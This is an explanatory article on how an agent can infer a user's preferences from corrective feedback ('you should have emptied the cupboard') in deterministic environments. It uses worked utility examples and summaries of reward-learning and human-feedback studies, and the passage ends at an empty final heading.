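# Learning what a user values from corrections of the form "you should have taken that action" in deterministic environments

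## What does "you should have taken that action" tell an agent?

An artificial agent, such as a household robot or a chess program, can learn what its user wants from corrections. The user watches the agent act and, after some of its actions, names a different action that would have been better. The user never gives a score. The agent has to work out from these corrections which states of the world the user prefers, well enough to behave sensibly in situations the user has never commented on.

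People teach agents by correcting them because goals are hard to write down. Engineers normally give a learning agent its goal as a formula that scores its behaviour. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what that formula should be for a robot that helps people at home. There is no good general answer, if only because households differ. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that was trained elsewhere and still has to learn where its new owners want their things put away. Owners may struggle to state such rules in advance, but they often notice immediately when the robot breaks one.

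No single research field covers this setting. In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from comparisons instead of numbers. In coactive learning, a system proposes a solution and the user returns a somewhat better one. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent tries to infer a goal from examples of good behaviour. All three rely on assumptions that only partly fit corrections, so their results need some checking before they are applied here.

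### A robot and a cupboard

At any moment the agent is in some *state*, a full description of the situation, and has a set of available *actions*. A transition function f gives the *successor state* f(s,a), which is the state the agent reaches by taking action a in state s. Much of the literature allows the result of an action to depend on chance. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), for example, defines it as a probability distribution over next states. In a *deterministic environment*, the state and action determine the next state, so a user who complains about a result can't be complaining about bad luck.

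An *end state* is a state that ends the task. A *policy* is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state. In a deterministic environment, the starting state and the policy together determine every later state and action.

The following invented example is small enough to check by hand. A robot stands in front of a cluttered cupboard whose door is open.

| State | Action | Successor state |
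|---|---|---|
| Start: cluttered cupboard, door open | close the door | C: clutter hidden (end state) |
| Start: cluttered cupboard, door open | empty the cupboard | E: contents on the floor |
| E: contents on the floor | sort | T: tidy cupboard (end state) |
| E: contents on the floor | stop | F: contents left on the floor (end state) |

E and F look the same to anyone who walks into the room, but the robot can still act in E and not in F. A policy specifies what the robot does at the start and what it does in E, so there are four policies. But the task can end in only three ways, because a policy's choice in E has no effect if the robot never gets there.

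The robot closes the door. The user, who has been watching, says: "You should have emptied the cupboard."

### What the remark contains, and what it lacks

An agent can take four things from this sentence:

- the state in which it acted (the open, cluttered cupboard);
- the action that it took (closing the door);
- another action that was available at that moment (emptying the cupboard);
- a direction: the user thinks the named action would have been better than the one the robot took.

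The agent can store a correction as a triple (s, a, b), meaning that in state s, b would have been better than a. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) describe another household robot, which goes to charge in the kitchen and hears "You should have gone to the living room". They call this imperative feedback and describe it as a command given in retrospect. The timing matters because if the user had said "empty the cupboard" beforehand, the robot would have had no action a to compare with b. It would have learned what to do, but not what that was better than.

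The triple assumes that the user knows what emptying the cupboard would have led to. If the user is wrong about the transition function, the remark reflects that mistake as much as a preference.

The triple leaves out a good deal, starting with how strongly the user prefers one outcome to the other. The user may have been faintly disappointed by the closed door or appalled by it, and could say the same sentence in both cases. *Utility* is a number that represents how good a state is for the user, and the agent never sees it. Suppose the tidy cupboard T has utility 10 for two users, but the hidden clutter C has utility 9 for the first and −500 for the second. If both expect the robot to sort what it takes out, both will tell it that it should have emptied the cupboard. If emptying the cupboard takes an hour or puts a glass vase at risk, it is probably still worth doing for the second user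 but probably not for the first, and the robot can't tell from the correction which user it has.

A correction gives the agent *ordinal* information, meaning which of two options is better but not by how much. *Cardinal* information would also include the size of the difference. Fürnkranz and colleagues use football as an example, where a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to put figures on the differences. Feedback in preference-based reinforcement learning is ordinal in general, as it "indicates relative instead of absolute utility values" (*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Survey*).

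The usual alternative is a *numeric reward*, a number the agent receives for a step. The agent tries to maximise the sum of these numbers over time, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Reward and utility are both numbers, but the agent receives the reward and can add it up, while it can only guess at the user's utility. From a reward of −3 for closing the door, the robot could learn something about how bad that action was, but not that it should have emptied the cupboard.

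The user also gives no reason for the correction. The user may dislike hidden mess, or may have lost a key last week and want to see everything in there. A user looking for the key might be content with F, the contents left on the floor, but a user who wants a tidy house would consider F the worst of the three results. The robot can't tell from the correction whether the user prefers E to C in itself or only values what the robot could have done next from E.

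A correction leaves out information about the other available actions. The cupboard example doesn't show this because the robot had only two choices, but a chess player usually has more.

### Annotated chess games

Chess players have long corrected each other in print. Annotators mark the moves of a finished game with a small set of standard symbols: "??" for a blunder, "?" for a bad move, "?!" for a dubious one, "!?" for an interesting one, "!" for a good one and "!!" for an excellent one. They grade positions with a separate set, which runs from a decisive advantage for White through equal chances to a decisive advantage for Black, and neither set uses numbers.

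Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss one such game after White's thirteenth move. Black, already in difficulty, moves the queen to g6, which the annotator marks "?". The annotator also grades two alternatives. Pushing a pawn to a5 gets "?!" because it is somewhat better than the queen move, though White still has the upper hand at the end of the annotator's line. Capturing on c2 with the knight gets "??" and leads to a clearly lost position for Black. The annotator therefore ranks a5 above Qg6 and Qg6 above Nxc2, but a reader can't tell from the annotation what percentage of games Black would win after each move.

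Now suppose that the annotator had written only "you should have played a5". There are six ways to rank three moves without ties, and this remark rules out the three that put Qg6 above a5. Three remain:

- a5, Qg6, Nxc2 (the annotator's actual view);
- a5, Nxc2, Qg6;
- Nxc2, a5, Qg6.

In the last of these, the blunder is the best move on the board, and a program that has only the correction can't rule that out. The correction also doesn't show that a5 is itself dubious, since a move can be better than the one played and still not be very good. The full annotation therefore gives more information than a correction, though neither contains numbers.

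Fürnkranz and colleagues warn that the marks for chess moves and the marks for positions are not interchangeable. An excellent move may be the only one that avoids immediate defeat and still leave the player in a poor position, while a bad move may miss a checkmate but leave the player comfortably ahead. Similarly, a user who corrects an agent is judging its action against the choices it had at the time, not judging how good the resulting state is.

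(Chess is deterministic in the sense that a move fixes the next position on the board. It isn't quite the cupboard, though, because an opponent then replies, and an annotator who prefers a5 is assuming something about the replies.)

In *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, Wirth and Fürnkranz say that annotators use symbols because people can't determine precise utility values for positions. They converted the annotations in a large database of games into preferences and used those to set the weights in a program's formula for evaluating positions. If strong players can't attach reliable numbers to positions in a game with fixed rules and a definite result, someone watching a robot tidy up seems unlikely to give better ones.

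### Other kinds of feedback

In a *demonstration*, the user shows the agent how to do the task. At the cupboard, the user would take everything out and sort it while the robot watched. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a demonstration as a choice from all the courses of action the person could have shown, so the agent can conclude that the demonstrated one is at least as good as every other. A correction compares only the action the user names with the one the agent took, and the user need not be able to carry out either.

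In a *requested comparison*, the agent asks the user which of two options is better. The agent chooses when to ask and which options to compare, so it can ask about whatever it is most unsure of. With corrections, the user decides when to speak and which alternative to name. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) work with a robot that never asks questions and a teacher who steps in whenever they think it necessary.

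*Approval or disapproval* is a judgment of a single action. Disapproval is close to a correction when there are only two options, as with "Don't close the door", but a chess player told that Qg6 was bad still has every other legal move to consider.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes comparisons as the relative version of evaluations, and corrections as the relative version of demonstrations. That seems right for the cupboard example. The user shows the robot better behaviour, as in a demonstration, but only for one step, and compares it with what the robot did.

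People rarely gave this kind of correction unprompted in an experiment by Sumers and colleagues. In the experiment, 104 pairs of people played a game in which one player steered a robot around to collect objects and the other, who could see what the objects were worth, sent chat messages between rounds. General praise or criticism appeared in 63% of the rounds, descriptions of what was valuable ("I think Yellow is bad") in 34%, and imperative feedback in only 6%, with some rounds containing more than one form. But the learner had 124 possible combinations of objects to choose from in each round, and Sumers and colleagues think that describing the best one was harder than saying which features were desirable. When a robot at a cupboard has only two possible actions, naming the better one is easy. People would probably give imperative feedback more often in that situation, though the experiment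 doesn't show how much more often.

Researchers use the word "correction" for several different things. Kaufmann and colleagues use it only for better behaviour that the user supplies after the agent has acted, and call it an intervention when the user steps in while the agent is still acting. Jeon and colleagues mean a physical push against a moving robot, from which the robot works out a smoothly altered path.

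*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies a setting closer to the cupboard example. A robot carries out its plan under supervision, and the human replaces an unacceptable action with an acceptable one. The robot then assumes that every other action in that state is unacceptable. This is a much stronger conclusion than the user's words support, and it is wrong whenever the state has more than one acceptable action. In the chess position, the robot would label both the queen move and the losing knight capture unacceptable. The paper also has a richer format in which the human says how severe the harm from the robot's action was, which provides some of the information about magnitude that a bare correction lacks.

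The closest match in Jeon and colleagues' list is "improvement", where the human gives the robot a better version of what it did. On their preferred reading, the robot concludes only that the new version is at least as good as its own, and infers nothing about any third possibility. But an improvement is a complete course of action, while the user in front of the cupboard has named only one step, so the robot has to work out what was supposed to come after it.

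## How is a correction written as a constraint on the user's preferences?

The robot can learn from "You should have emptied the cupboard" only by turning it into an inequality between utilities. The inequality depends on what the user expected to happen once the cupboard was empty.

Researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning call a comparison of two actions in the same state an action preference. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as b ≻ₛ a, meaning that the expert prefers action b to action a in state s. Like the correction itself, this notation doesn't specify what the expert is judging. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) points out that it may be the immediate result or the long-term one. An expert who judges the long-term result may assume that the agent will act optimally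 afterwards, or that it will follow some particular policy. The survey covers environments where actions can have random results. In a deterministic environment, every action has one certain result, so each of these judgments becomes a comparison between specific states.

### Three readings of one sentence

On the *next-state reading*, the user compares the two successor states as they stand:

u(f(s,b)) > u(f(s,a))

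In the cupboard example, this gives u(E) > u(C), which means the user would rather have the contents on the floor than clutter behind a closed door, whatever the robot does next. The user who has lost a key may well mean this by the correction.

On the *best-continuation reading*, the user compares what the robot could still achieve after each action. Suppose the user cares only about how the task ends. Let V*(s) be the utility of the best end state that the robot can still reach from s. The best-continuation value of an action is then the V* of its successor state, so Q*(s,a) = V*(f(s,a)), and the correction means:

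Q*(s,b) > Q*(s,a)

Closing the door ends the task in C, so the value of closing it is u(C). After emptying the cupboard, the robot can still reach T by sorting or F by stopping, so the value of emptying is the larger of u(T) and u(F). The constraint is max(u(T), u(F)) > u(C).

On the *present-policy reading*, the user compares what this robot would actually have gone on to do. If its policy is to stop after emptying the cupboard, it would have ended up in F, and the correction means u(F) > u(C). If its policy is to sort, the correction means u(T) > u(C).

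| Reading | Constraint from "You should have emptied the cupboard" | What the user must be able to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | u(E) > u(C) | the result of one action |
| Best continuation | max(u(T), u(F)) > u(C) | the best way to finish from there |
| Present policy, if the robot would stop | u(F) > u(C) | what this robot would do next |

Suppose a user assigns utilities of 10 to the tidy cupboard T, 5 to the hidden clutter C and 0 to the contents left on the floor F. On the best-continuation reading, this user could sincerely make the remark, since 10 is more than 5. On the present-policy reading, with a robot that would stop after emptying the cupboard, they couldn't, since 0 is less than 5. If the robot wrongly uses the present-policy reading, it concludes that the user prefers F to C. It will then empty the cupboard even when there is no time to sort the contents, and leave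 them on the floor.

The readings sometimes coincide. E and F look the same, so u(E) = u(F) for a user who judges only by looks, and the constraints u(E) > u(C) and u(F) > u(C) are equivalent.

The readings also make different demands on the user. Wirth and colleagues consider long-term action preferences demanding because the expert has to know how things would turn out. The present-policy reading demands less if the user can see what the policy does. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared actions using simulations called roll-outs, which try an action and then follow a given policy. In a deterministic environment, one roll-out per action is enough if the policy is also deterministic.

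But the present-policy reading also has a drawback, because the robot's policy changes as it learns. A robot that used to stop after emptying the cupboard may later learn to sort. If it then interprets the old correction using its new policy, it gets u(T) > u(C), which isn't what the user meant. So the robot has to store the policy it had when it was corrected, or at least the end state it would have reached, along with the triple (s, a, b).

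So far, only the end of the task has counted. A user may also mind an hour of mess on the floor. To allow for this, the robot can add up the utilities of the states it passes through, with the discount factor γ for later ones. The best-continuation constraint becomes:

u(E) + γ max(u(T), u(F)) > u(C)

If γ is 0, only the next state matters, so the constraint is the next-state one. If γ is 1 and the user doesn't mind the mess in the meantime, so that u(E) is 0, it is the best-continuation constraint. If γ is 1 and u(E) is −3, the constraint is that the better of T and F must be better than C by more than 3. The next-state and best-continuation readings are therefore the ends of a range, and a user's reading could fall anywhere in it. Experiments are needed to find out which reading people tend to have in mind.

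Even if a user does mean the next state, the robot may have trouble using that information in a longer task. Wirth and colleagues note that short-term preferences between states don't settle trade-offs, such as whether an agent should visit an excellent state once or a fairly good one several times.

### How corrections narrow down the possibilities

The *feasible set* contains every utility function that is consistent with the corrections so far. Utility functions are hard to list, but for the cupboard it is enough to list the six possible orderings of the three end states without ties. The table shows how the corrections affect these orderings on the best-continuation reading.

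The first correction, "You should have emptied the cupboard", requires T or F to rank above C, so it rules out the two orderings with C at the top. The next time, the robot empties the cupboard, reaches E and stops. The user says, "You should have sorted." Sorting and stopping both end the task, so there is no continuation to interpret, and all three readings give the constraint u(T) > u(F).

| Ordering, best first | After the first correction | After the second correction |
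|---|---|---|
| T, C, F | possible | possible |
| T, F, C | possible | possible |
| F, T, C | possible | ruled out |
| F, C, T | possible | ruled out |
| C, T, F | ruled out | ruled out |
| C, F, T | ruled out | ruled out |

Both remaining orderings rank the tidy cupboard highest, so the robot can now infer that it should empty the cupboard and then sort. It still can't infer whether the user prefers hidden clutter to a heap on the floor, and under this interpretation, no further correction in this small world can resolve this.

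The other readings give different feasible sets for the same two corrections. On the present-policy reading, if the robot would have stopped, the first correction leaves the three orderings that rank F above C, and the second leaves only T, F, C. On the next-state reading, the first correction is about E and leaves all six orderings of the end states open. The second then leaves three, including C, T, F, which ranks hidden clutter highest.

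Choosing the present-policy reading because it narrows down the possible orderings fastest would be a mistake. If the user's real ordering is T, C, F and they were thinking of the best continuation, the robot would rule out that ordering after one correction.

The first correction ruled out a third of the orderings, whereas a comparison of two outcomes rules out half. In Jeon and colleagues' geometric description, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, a comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two along a flat surface, and the robot discards one side. The best-continuation constraint rules out less because it is satisfied if either T or F beats C, so the robot can discard only the utilities for which C beats both.

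This generalises. Suppose that action b leaves m end states within reach, that a leaves n others, and that none are shared. The best of all m + n end states is then on b's side in a fraction m/(m+n) of the orderings, and the correction keeps exactly those. At the cupboard, m is 2 and n is 1, so two thirds remain. If emptying the cupboard had opened up 99 possible endings, the same remark would have kept 99% of the orderings. If the user had instead said "You should have closed the door", only a third would have remained, all with C at the top, and the robot would have known the best policy after one correction. (These are shares of orderings, not probabilities. A robot that already thinks some orderings are more likely than others will learn more or less than this.)

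So a correction towards an action that keeps many options open gives the robot little evidence about which outcome the user wants. It is still useful, because the robot learns to keep those options open.

### Better or best?

"You should have emptied the cupboard" could mean that emptying it was better than what the robot did, or that it was the best thing the robot could have done. These two meanings are equivalent if the robot had only two actions to choose from, but they differ greatly if it had more.

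If the correction means only that b is better than a, the robot gets one inequality, Q*(s,b) > Q*(s,a). This rules out a as the best action, but a third action could still be better than both. If the correction means that b is the best action, the robot gets the inequality Q*(s,b) ≥ Q*(s,c) for each available action c. No third action can then be better than b, but the inequalities don't rank the other actions against each other.

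In the annotated chess game, if "you should have played a5" means that a5 was better than the move played, three of the six possible orderings of the three moves remain. If it means that a5 was the best move, only two remain, and the program can rule out the losing knight capture as the strongest move. With 30 legal moves, "best" leaves one in 30 of all possible rankings, compared with half for "better".

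For complete courses of action, Jeon and colleagues write demonstrations as "best" constraints and improvements as "better" constraints. Systems don't always follow this distinction in practice. Jeon and colleagues mention an earlier robot system, built by Jain and colleagues, that treated its users' improvements as demonstrations but took only a small step towards each one.

A cautious robot should conclude only that b is better than a. This is true whether the user meant that b is the best action or just that it is better than a, unless b is the best action and a is equally good. However, a robot that draws only this conclusion learns more slowly from users who are naming the best action.

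Sumers and colleagues' treatment of such remarks fits neither interpretation. Their program identifies the behaviour a remark refers to and assigns a positive score to that behaviour's features. For example, "Top left would have been better", from a player who wanted the robot to collect the objects in that corner instead, gets a score of +17. The program then estimates the value of each feature by linear regression, so the features of the recommended corner tend to go up in value. For this kind of remark, the calculation doesn't use the corner the robot actually visited.

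Scoring the recommended action as good seems reasonable in a game where the recommended corner is usually a good one. It is a mistake when the user recommends an action that is only less bad than the one taken, such as the dubious pawn move in the chess game. A program that stores only the comparison between the two actions avoids this mistake.

### Allowing for mistakes

With strict inequalities, one mistaken correction can permanently remove the user's true preferences from the feasible set. The usual remedy is to treat a correction as evidence that makes some utility functions more likely and others less likely.

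Jeon and colleagues write a correction as a constraint using a framework called *reward-rational choice*. The robot treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options and assumes that people tend to choose options with high reward. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) calls this a recipe with two ingredients: the *choice set*, which contains the options the person had, and a *grounding function*, which translates each option into robot behaviour so that the robot can work out the option's reward.

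The person at the cupboard uttered a sentence, which has no utility of its own. The simplest choice set for a correction has two members, the action the robot took and the action the user named. The grounding function maps each action to what it would have led to, and that outcome depends on which of the three readings is used. Emptying the cupboard can stand for the state E, the best end state reachable from E, or the end state that the robot's policy would have produced.

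For ordinary language, Jeon and colleagues suggest another grounding, in which all the behaviours that fit the words are equally likely. In the cupboard example, "emptying" would then be worth the average of u(T) and u(F), since the robot could have sorted or stopped, and the correction would mean that this average exceeds u(C). This is true if the utilities of T, C and F are 10, 1 and 0, but false if they are 10, 9 and 0, although the ordering is the same. A robot that uses this grounding therefore can't work with orderings alone. It also assumes the user thinks a tidy cupboard and a heap on the floor are equally likely results. For a user who has a particular finish in mind, the best continuation seems a more natural choice of grounding.

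The next step is a formula for how reliably people choose. In the *Boltzmann choice model*, better options are exponentially more likely. With two options and best-continuation values, the probability that the user picks b is:

P(b) = exp(βQ*(s,b)) / (exp(βQ*(s,a)) + exp(βQ*(s,b)))

This is the same as 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), where d is Q*(s,b) − Q*(s,a) and β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. If β is 0, the user picks at random. As β grows, the user almost always picks the better option, and in the limit the formula becomes the hard constraint, except for ties. Jeon and colleagues justify choosing this formula over others on the grounds that, if we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the Boltzmann model is the distribution with the highest entropy that fits this knowledge without adding further assumptions. A larger average shortfall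 means a smaller β.

Here is one update worked through. The robot considers two hypotheses about the user and thinks that they are equally likely:

- the tidy user, with utilities of 1 for T, 0.5 for C and 0 for F;
- the user who likes closed doors, with 0.5 for T, 1 for C and 0 for F.

Let β be 2, and suppose the user says the robot should have emptied the cupboard. For the tidy user, emptying is worth 1 and closing the door 0.5, so d is 0.5 and the probability of the remark is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. For the other user, d is −0.5 and the probability is about 0.27. The two users have equal prior probabilities, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the user is the tidy one rises from 0.5 to about 0.73. It would have risen to about 0.99 with β at 10, and to 1 with hard constraints.

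If the user makes the same remark on another day, and the two remarks are independent given the user's utilities, the probability rises to about 0.88. Later corrections can therefore outweigh an occasional mistaken one, but they don't help if the user makes the same mistake every time.

The Boltzmann model also lets the robot learn about the *size* of a preference from a correction that only gives its direction. Suppose that the second correction is "You should have sorted". Both users prefer T to F, so as a hard constraint this correction doesn't distinguish between them. But the gap between T and F is 1 for the tidy user and 0.5 for the other, and the model makes a correction more likely when the gap is larger. The probability of the tidy user therefore rises from 0.73 to about 0.77. This extra information is spurious if the user's reliability doesn't depend on the gap in the way the model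 assumes.

### What did the user have to choose from?

In the calculation above, the robot assumed that the user was choosing between two actions. If it assumes instead that the user picked the best available option, the choice set is larger, and the result can change completely.

Suppose the robot has a third action at the start, calling in a professional cleaner. This is worth 2 to the tidy user and 0 to the user who likes closed doors, who doesn't want strangers in the cupboard. The user again says "You should have emptied the cupboard." If the robot takes this to mean "better than closing the door", the cleaner is irrelevant and the probability that the user is tidy is still 0.73. If it takes the remark to mean "best of the three", the user must also prefer emptying the cupboard to calling the cleaner, which is unlikely for a tidy user. The probability of the remark is now only about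 0.11 for the tidy user and 0.24 for the other one. The probability that the user is tidy therefore falls to about 0.32, and the robot concludes that a user who asked for the cupboard to be emptied probably wants the door closed.

The user may not have thought of the cleaner. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives a similar example from a supermarket. A shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in the flashy packet and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheap packet, which has more peanuts, concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

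Experiments tested the effect with simulated people who gave demonstrations on a grid with lava and a goal square. In one experiment, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" sounds like the place to stop. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, but the person showed a long route through some lava. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had considered the lava-free route and rejected it, so it learned a badly wrong reward function. Its own route scored 0.666 lower than the one it would have chosen if it had known which routes the person was considering.

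The error doesn't always matter. In randomised trials with many different choice sets, the median loss was zero. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would have given the same feedback from either set and each set is as likely to be the real one as the assumed one. Their work concerns demonstrations, so the figures don't carry over to corrections, but the mechanism should, because the "best" interpretation of a correction also requires the robot to guess which alternatives the user thought about. Under the "better" interpretation, the robot needs only the two alternatives that the user certainly had in mind.

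Some recent theory avoids the guess by having the learner show both options. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025), the learner shows two actions at each state it visits and observes which one is preferred, as when a website shows a visitor two items and records the choice. The resulting comparison has the same form as a correction, but the learner requests it.

Users may also depart from the model's assumptions because someone who corrects a robot is usually trying to teach it. A teacher might name the most instructive action even when a different one would have been slightly better. Milli proves that when the person and the robot share a goal, assuming that the person simply picks good options is more robust than assuming that they are teaching, and her experiments with human data support this. The Boltzmann model may therefore be a sensible default for corrections even though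 it ignores teaching.

### The same formula applied to a language model

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the next-state formula to estimate what a language model agent values. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It moved left, right, up or down through a small grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each move had only one possible result.

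Because the environment is deterministic, each action can be scored by the value of its successor state, f(s,a). The probability of a move is modeled as proportional to exp(βg(f(s,a))), where g is the unknown value of a state. The method then finds the g that best explains the moves the model made, using features from the model's internal activations to describe each state. This is inverse reinforcement learning with a Boltzmann choice model that looks one step ahead.

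The data came from 3,194 decisions. On states held back from the fitting, the estimated values predicted 45.2% of the moves that the language model made after reasoning in text and 29.2% of those it made without reasoning. Guessing uniformly at random among the four moves would give 25%. Okcu and colleagues warn against comparing the two percentages directly, because the moves made without reasoning were very unevenly spread over the four directions. In a separate experiment in a grid with four rooms, they replaced the model's moves with optimal ones, left the inputs and the fitting procedure unchanged, and saw accuracy rise from 45.4% to 96.0%. So the procedure can recover a clear ordering of states when the choices follow one, and the model's choices followed one much less closely.

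The gap in the paper's title is the value, measured by g, that the agent loses by not taking the best action given where it seems to believe it is. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. These figures are in the units of the fitted values, and Okcu and colleagues say that only the ordering of actions in g is meaningful, not the absolute values.

This method estimates the agent's values from the agent's own choices, without any corrections from a user. It treats each move as a choice among all four directions, so each move is evidence about which action is best. To learn a user's values from corrections, one would fit g to those corrections, with only the action the user named and the action the agent took in the denominator.

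The formula could express either the next-state or the best-continuation reading, because in a deterministic environment both assign a number to each successor state and compare those numbers. At the cupboard, both require g(E) > g(C). On the next-state reading, g(E) is how much the user likes having the contents on the floor, and it can be any number. On the best-continuation reading, g(E) has to equal the larger of g(T) and g(F), so the robot also learns something about later states from a correction about emptying the cupboard. Okcu and colleagues don't impose such a link between the values of neighbouring states. An agent that plans ahead will tend to move towards states from which it can reach the goal, so their g probably reflects both how good a state is and what it leads to.

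## Do people mean the next state or what it leads to?

A user who says "You should have emptied the cupboard" may be thinking of the contents on the floor or of the tidy cupboard that could follow. Researchers have tested whether people's feedback on an action depends on anything beyond its immediate result, though they used ratings and comparisons instead of corrections.

### The same step, praised and scolded

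In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to cross a small grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without walking through green squares. After every step, the trainer set a slider that ran from punishment (scolding, a mild electric shock) to reward (praise, treats), and the experimenters coded its position from −50 to 50.

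The experimenters had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. One group of trainers had a "bad" dog, which walked straight through the green squares on its first two runs. Another group had an "alright" dog, which avoided the green squares but took a detour, and a third had a "good" dog, which took the shortest permitted route. On the third run, every dog took the detour, so all the trainers rated the same first step between the same two squares.

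| Dog's behaviour on the first two runs | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers of the bad dog tended to praise the step, while trainers in the other two groups tended to punish it. If the trainers had been rating the square that the dog reached, or the best route still open to the dog from that square, the three groups should have given similar ratings.

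MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles an *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the agent's current policy, V^π(s) is the value of following π from state s, and Q^π(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following π. The detour has a positive advantage for a bad dog, because it improves on the dog's current behavior, but a negative advantage for a good dog, which already does better.

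The ratings only partly fit this proposal. The alright dog repeated its earlier behavior exactly on its third run, so its first step had zero advantage, yet its trainers gave the lowest average rating. The difference between the alright and good groups wasn't statistically significant. The alright dog's trainers may have been comparing the step with the best route as well as with the dog's past behavior.

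For corrections, part of this problem disappears. A correction compares two actions in the same state, and V^π(s) is the same for both, so it cancels:

A^π(s,b) − A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,b) − Q^π(s,a)

As the dog improves, a trainer may praise it for taking the detour one week and scold it for the same detour the next. The trainer can still consistently rank the short route above the detour and the detour above the green squares. The cancellation doesn't show whether the trainer is judging actions by the agent's present policy or by the best continuation.

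The experiment also suggests that trainers often reward an action that improves on what the agent does now, even if a better action exists. If they choose corrections the same way, they will often name an action that is better than the agent's but not the best.

### Praise as a message about value

MacGlashan and colleagues built their proposal into a learning method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It makes an action more likely after a positive rating and less likely after a negative one, with larger changes for ratings further from zero. They compared it with TAMER, an earlier method that treats each rating as a sample of a fixed score for the action and picks the action with the highest estimated score.

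One trainer taught five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. With COACH, the robot learned each behaviour in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the two that the trainer built up from parts. The trainer was a co-author of the paper, so the comparison gives little evidence about ordinary users. In one of the TAMER failures, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still in front of a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it then drove forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier burst of rewards and so lowered the robot's score for staying still.

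A correction can't cause this failure. "You should have stayed still" ranks staying still above driving forward, no matter how often or emphatically the user says it.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) make a related argument about people in *Social is special*. They argue that praise and punishment work best when the learner treats them as information about the value of an action, meaning the rewards it leads to, instead of as rewards in themselves. In their example, a mother encourages a toddler who is trying to open a box and then leaves, and the toddler keeps trying until the box opens. A learner that only wanted encouragement would have had no reason to go on after the mother left.

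Ho and colleagues add that values have to be consistent with one another in a way that rewards don't. If someone opens a jar of honey only to eat the honey, then opening the jar can't be worth much unless reaching into it is too. Likewise, under the best-continuation reading, emptying the cupboard can't be worth much unless sorting it is too.

### What people chose in a delivery game

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether people look ahead. They taught people a game in which a van drives around a 10 × 10 grid of streets. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and each move has a small cost that depends on the road surface. Coins add a dollar and roadblocks subtract one. No move has a random result. The participants first played the game, then watched pairs of short drives and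 said which they preferred. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

They compared two explanations of these choices. On the first, which most earlier work had assumed, people add up the rewards within each drive and tend to prefer the larger sum. On the second, people tend to prefer the drive with less *regret*, the value lost by acting as the van did instead of as well as possible. In a deterministic environment, the regret of a drive is

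V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

V* assumes the best continuation. A car that is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it has lost no reward yet. A car that was about to crash but was only scraped has lost some. The speeding car is better under the first explanation, and the scraped car is better under the second.

If each drive is a single move and both start in the same state, V*(start) cancels and the regret model compares Q*(s,b) with Q*(s,a), as the best-continuation reading does. The summed-reward model compares only the rewards the van gets for the two moves, as the next-state reading does. So the study tests two of the three readings, although it uses longer drives and comparisons that the experimenters requested.

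| Model | Average loss on held-out choices (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the choice people made. Losses of 0.69, 0.62 and 0.57 correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicts people's choices better than summed reward, but neither predicts them very well. A separate test supports the view that people look ahead. Among pairs of drives with the same difference in summed reward, people's preferences still correlated with how much each drive had improved the van's prospects (a rank correlation of at least 0.3).

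Knox and colleagues then used each model to learn a reward function from the choices, computed the best policy for it, and scored that policy with the game's real rewards. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always produced near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often, although the difference at 18 wasn't statistically significant. The experimenters had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the summed-reward model's results, because without that batch its policies were worse than random driving.

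The instructions gave participants good reason to look ahead, since the stated aim was to make as much money as possible by the end. A user at home has no such instructions and may care about the next hour as well as the final result. The study also provides little evidence about the present-policy reading, because participants who watch two short drives have no particular driver in mind whose habits would determine what happens next. A user who corrects a household robot has probably been watching it for weeks.

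### When the user is wrong about what follows

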